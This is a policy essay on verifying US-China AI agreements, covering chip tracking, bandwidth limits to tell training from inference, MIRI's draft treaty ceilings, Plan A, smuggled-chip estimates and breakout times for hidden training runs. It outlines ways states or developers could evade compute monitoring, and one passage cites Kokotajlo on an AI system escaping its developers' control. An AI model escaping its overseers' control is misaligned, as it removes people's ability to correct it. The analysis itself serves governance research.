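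China's AI chip production is still small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. For now, a country that wanted a large hidden stock would have to get most of it from abroad. American investigators already track part of this trade by hiding location trackers in shipments they suspect will be diverted to China, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*.

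### Checking what declared chips do

Verifiers need to know what the chips run as well as where they are, because an operator can declare a data centre and still break the rules there. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims that outsiders might want to check without weakening the owner's security or exposing its trade secrets, including claims about safety tests, the size of training runs and the uses of a finished model.

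Most designs concentrate on telling training from inference, which means running an existing model. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange corrections to its weights. Chips that only answer questions send out little except text. Inspectors could therefore disconnect the fast links between racks (cabinets of chips) and limit how much data each rack sends. Suppose the limit is 10 megabytes a second, which is ample for text. One full set of corrections to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would then take more than a day to send:

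10^12 bytes ÷ 10^7 bytes per second = 10^5 seconds ≈ 28 hours

Ordinary training makes such an exchange every few seconds, but developers are learning to train with less communication. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, described work at Google DeepMind that cut the data sent between distant sites about a hundredfold. If the same saving applied here, the 28 hours would shrink to about 17 minutes.

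Inspectors could also record the data that enters and leaves a rack and rerun a random sample on a computer they trust. If they rerun one answer in a thousand, an operator who fakes a thousand answers has a 37% chance of going undetected, and one who fakes five thousand has less than a 1% chance.

The inspectors' computer would then hold the model's weights and perhaps users' questions. A very slow outgoing connection would protect the weights, since a trillion-weight model would take about 250 years to leak at a thousand bits per second. It would not protect ideas, because a one-page description of a new training method would leak in about 16 seconds. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, could let an operator show that it ran the declared computation without revealing the weights, but producing a proof still takes far more computing than the work it covers. Until such tools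 improve, inspectors would have to either see secrets or trust the operator.

### The draft agreement's low ceiling

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, believes that superintelligence (AI better than people at every mental task) would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. Its draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

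Under the draft, anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The draft would also set two limits on training runs. The last column shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each limit, assuming each chip runs at 40% of its peak of 10^15 operations a second.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
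| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 18 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than 5 years |

The ban starts at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American ones. Training the larger gpt-oss model, which took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, would have broken it. The institute set the ceiling low because nobody can reliably predict at what scale a dangerous ability will appear. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to control its use, which requires more intrusive inspection.

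Developers could get round the 16-chip limit by linking small clusters. A hundred clusters of 16 chips, each below the limit, would reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days if linking them wasted no computing capacity, and the chips would have cost about $50 million in 2025. In practice, slow connections would waste much of that capacity, and the joint run would be illegal. But no inspectors would be stationed at the sites, so discovery would depend on sales records, informants or intelligence.

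The draft would also restrict research, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed. At the threefold fall each year that the institute assumes, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The institute concedes that without limits on research, any regime that was not draconian would last only a few years, because ordinary computers would eventually be enough.

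Inspectors cannot count research as they can count chips, so the institute hopes to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and the fact that few people, perhaps only tens of thousands, have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods from an agreed list, since a new method would be evidence of banned research. This could expose careless violators, but careful ones would keep new methods out of monitored data centres.

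### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, proposes a more permissive design. In its year-by-year scenario, Plan A, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this course but does not predict it.

*What Is AI 2040* (Hamamoto, 2026), a business column, summarises a scenario in which the search for AI chips starts with chip factories and companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declaring their large sales and purchases. Within a year, investigators account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI compute, about 2,800 H100-equivalents. They cannot trace about 1% of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no customer records or owners scrapped the chips. Satellite images reveal half of the untraced chips, and both governments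 offer cash and amnesty for the rest.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, gives a slightly different figure, with investigators locating 98.5% of existing chips. The plan assumes that a government cheating as hard as it can would hide the other 1.5%. The located chips would go to licensed data centres that both sides audit, and auditors at the factories would make sure that new chips went there too. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the initial hardware cost at several billion dollars and the later cost at 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

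Plan A allows AI to keep improving. After a pause of about a year, companies resume training under a ceiling that both governments raise together, and must publish their research. The number of chips grows to the equivalent of 60 billion H100s by 2034.

### What the estimate of a decade assumes

Alexander reports the project's calculation that the hidden 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to win a decisive advantage. The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, each generation arriving faster than the last.

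A hidden project would be slow mainly because it has little compute, so the estimate depends on how much less compute it has than the open projects. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by another research group, cites the project's rule of thumb that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The table applies that rule in reverse, which gives only a rough guide. It assumes the scenario's world has 200 million H100-equivalents in 2029, half of them doing AI research.

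| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Compute that would produce an explosion in one year | Time for the hidden project |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000, as in the scenario's version of Chinese cheating | 100 million | 41 years |
| 500,000 | 10 million | 8 years |
| 3 million, or 1.5% of the world's chips | 100 million | 12 years |
| 3 million | 10 million | 2 years |

The hidden project needs more than a decade only if it has less than about a twenty-seventh of the compute in the middle column. That is plausible if an explosion would require all the world's research chips, but much less plausible if one leading company could start an explosion alone.

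The estimate also assumes that the hidden stock never grows, which requires complete control of new production, and that the deal begins before AI has automated much of AI research. Algorithms are a harder problem because Plan A makes companies publish theirs, so the hidden project would have them too. To limit this, Plan A would steer open research towards larger models instead of better algorithms, because a secret project cannot copy compute. But Forethought points out that a cheat could also use the most dangerous published algorithms, which regulators would forbid companies to use.

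A decisive lead is a high threshold for judging the danger of a hidden project, because the project could train a model that helps design pathogens long before it overtakes anyone. The institute's draft would stop the open laboratories from advancing, so a hidden project would overtake them sooner than under Plan A.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert effort would have less than a 10% chance of victory and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. A reader of its blog replied that China could sign the deal and cheat anyway, since slowing America down would already be a gain. This objection is strong if a cheat expects little punishment for getting caught, which Plan A tries to prevent by threatening to destroy the cheat's data centres.

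### Chips that have already gone missing

Smuggling makes sellers' records a less reliable guide to who holds AI chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

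Epoch made two estimates and combined them. One started with indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents left legitimate trade. Two cases make up nine tenths of this total. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 processors. Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Like UNSCOM's accounting for Iraq's growth medium, this comparison shows that something is missing but not where it went.

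To allow for undetected cases, Epoch assumed that investigators had found between 10% and 80% of the diverted chips, most likely about a quarter, which gave a median of 530,000. The other estimate multiplied the number of dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal, by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The two results overlap, which is mildly reassuring, but both rest on guesses about unobserved transactions.

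Plan A assumes that 1.5% of the world's chips are hidden. Epoch's median is about twice that share, and its upper figure is nearly five times that share. The gap is far wider if the 1.5% refers to China's own chips, as Alexander's wording suggests, since by Epoch's figures that would have been only about 30,000 H100-equivalents in 2025.

Under a treaty, however, inspectors could find many smuggled chips by questioning dealers, buyers and data centre staff in China, who know where they are and whom American investigators cannot reach. In Plan A's scenario, the 660,000 would also be only 0.3% of the world's stock by 2029. A shrinking share matters little for the draft agreement, though, because its ceiling is a fixed number of operations. Smugglers also moved about three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, and inspectors would need help from the Chinese government, which has a reason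 to hide the chips. Export records alone therefore cannot support either plan.

### How long a hidden training run would take

The breakout formula works for chips if the amount needed is a number of operations. Take 10^27 FLOP, ten times the American legal threshold, and Epoch's median stock:

660,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2.64 × 10^20 FLOP per second

10^27 ÷ (2.64 × 10^20) ≈ 3.8 million seconds ≈ 44 days

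| Hidden stock (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 FLOP (the draft's ceiling) | 10^26 FLOP (American threshold) | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,800 (Plan A's declaration threshold) | 10 days | 2.8 years | 28 years |
| 290,000 (Epoch's lower figure) | 2.4 hours | 10 days | 100 days |
| 660,000 (median) | 1 hour | 4.4 days | 44 days |
| 1.6 million (upper figure) | 26 minutes | 1.8 days | 18 days |

These times assume that one organisation controls all the chips and can use them together. Many buyers hold them, and collecting them would take months and might attract attention. But the estimate of 40% of 10^15 operations per second may be too low. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that 27 million H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, which implies roughly three times as much work per chip. At that rate, the 44 days would fall to 14.

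Either way, a government that discovered the run after it started would have weeks to respond. Sanctions take longer than that, so the draft agreement and Plan A both depend on finding the chips beforehand. At a single site, 660,000 H100s would need about 800 megawatts, which would be hard to conceal. If they were spread over 130 sites, they would be hard to identify by their power use, and distributed training makes spreading them out more practical. This strengthens the case for tracking chips instead of searching for buildings.

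### Chips that pile up

Training a model does not use up the chips, so the 660,000 hidden chips could complete a 10^27 run in 44 days and then start another, about eight times a year. Without new supplies, the hidden stock would slowly wear out and fall behind newer chips, so a regime that controlled the factories would become safer against hidden chips over time.

A data centre with declared chips could quickly switch from serving customers to a forbidden run, and unlike a smuggler's warehouse it would already have power, cooling and staff. The institute considered dismantling the chips and their factories, which might force a cheat to spend a decade or more rebuilding. It decided against this because people could then no longer use today's AI. It relies on inspection and a willingness to enforce the rules to compensate for leaving the chips in place.

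Plan A has this problem on a much larger scale. Forethought calculates that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. By the project's rule of thumb, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Gan's model of a pause shows the same effect happening more slowly.

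As a remedy, the project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, leaving each country's data centres exposed to the other's forces. Chips would also need regular permission messages from the rival country to keep working. If one side cheated, the other would cut off the messages and destroy the cheater's data centres.

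Forethought doubts that a government would detect cheating within days, or destroy the data centres fast enough if it did. Its most serious doubt is whether the government would decide to attack at all. In nuclear deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because the other would strike back. Here, the victim of cheating would have to attack first, knowing that it would lose its own data centres in return, and eventually factories and robots as well. An exchange of attacks would also leave China further behind. Forethought estimates that by 2040 China would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much after both sides had destroyed what they could reach. This objection seems convincing, since governments have often declined to carry out threats that would have harmed them far less.

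Forethought leans towards the reverse policy, which would freeze the number of chips and let algorithms improve slowly. The drawback is that algorithms, unlike chips, leak to hidden projects. Plan A gives hidden projects less help but leaves the declared stock more dangerous if the deal collapses. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the AI 2040 project's own estimate of a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. That risk is at least as worrying as a hidden project that needs more than ten years to win.

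### Who decides, and who is watched

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how both governments would see what everyone's chips are doing but gives no procedure for deciding what to allow. One of the plan's writers replied that the team had left this open on purpose and that even a loosely organised regime would improve on the present. Baruch's quarrel with Moscow over the veto suggests that the procedure matters more than this reply implies. When inspectors find something ambiguous, somebody must decide whether it is a violation, and under either design the two governments with the most to gain from a favourable ruling would dominate the decision.

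Other critics fear that governments would monitor everyone's computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers that an H100 costs about $40,000, that no phone or laptop contains anything like it, and that hundreds of small chips linked together are a poor substitute because they communicate too slowly. This argument works well for Plan A's declaration threshold of 2,800 chips. It is weaker for the draft's threshold of 16, which would cover university laboratories and small companies, and it becomes weaker for both as algorithms improve. Alexander expects that a dangerous model may one day need only the equipment of an academic laboratory, and thinks trustless agreements will be impossible after that.

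### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Critics of the whole approach argue that arms control counts and caps things that have one purpose, such as warheads, so the count gives some measure of the danger. They say a count of chips measures the danger very poorly, because the same chip can answer homework questions or train a model to attack power stations.

The objection applies better to missile treaties than to controls on dual-use plants. The 2015 deal with Iran limited both the number of centrifuges and what they could produce, and inspectors could measure enrichment from a small sample. The draft agreement and Plan A likewise regulate what chips do, but they don't limit how many exist. Their main difficulty is that no measurement of a model is as simple as measuring enrichment, and compute, which is the easiest to check, is a poor measure of danger.

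Baker's 2023 review of nuclear verification concluded that, with enough preparation, the problems of verifying an AI treaty could be no worse than those that nuclear arms control has managed. That preparation would mean developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and setting up an early, incomplete inspection system with the legal authority to expand quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe drew a less hopeful lesson from 1946, when support for international control turned out to be shallow.

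Kokotajlo thinks one difference between AI and nuclear weapons should make agreement on AI easier. A bomb rarely threatens the country that owns it, but an AI system might escape its developers' control, and a president could use one against domestic opponents far more easily than a warhead. The leading country therefore has its own reasons for restraint. Kokotajlo prefers the comparison with the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose officials coordinated constantly despite deep mistrust. But neither ally doubted that their common enemy was dangerous. Governments do not yet agree that superintelligence is dangerous, and Zvi reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the loudest objection to the plan is that the threat is not real.

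### Monitoring without limits

A weaker agreement would require governments only to share information. Each side would declare its large data centres and training runs and let the other check them, but neither would promise to stay below a ceiling. The staged version of the institute's treaty starts with such transparency measures, and Plan A depends on declarations in its first year. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, says in a comment quoted by Zvi that verification and strong transparency would "go pretty far" even without the rest. The UN brief suggests that a shared source of facts about AI could reduce the risk of conflict and make the technology easier to share.

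Under this version, governments would not have to agree on what is too dangerous, inspectors would not have to judge research, and a company could prove the size of a run without showing its contents. Accurate information might also calm fears, because a government that overestimates its rival's progress has the same reason to hurry as one that is actually behind.

The same information could make a government hurry if it showed that the rival was ahead, and a list of data centres could help an attacker choose targets, as Iran may have concluded in June 2025. Monitoring would shorten detection time for declared sites but not for hidden chips. Without an agreed limit, no training run would be a violation, so monitoring would not provide the "red light" that Acheson's consultants wanted. If a rival began an alarmingly large run, a government might have a few weeks' notice but would have no rule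 under which to object.
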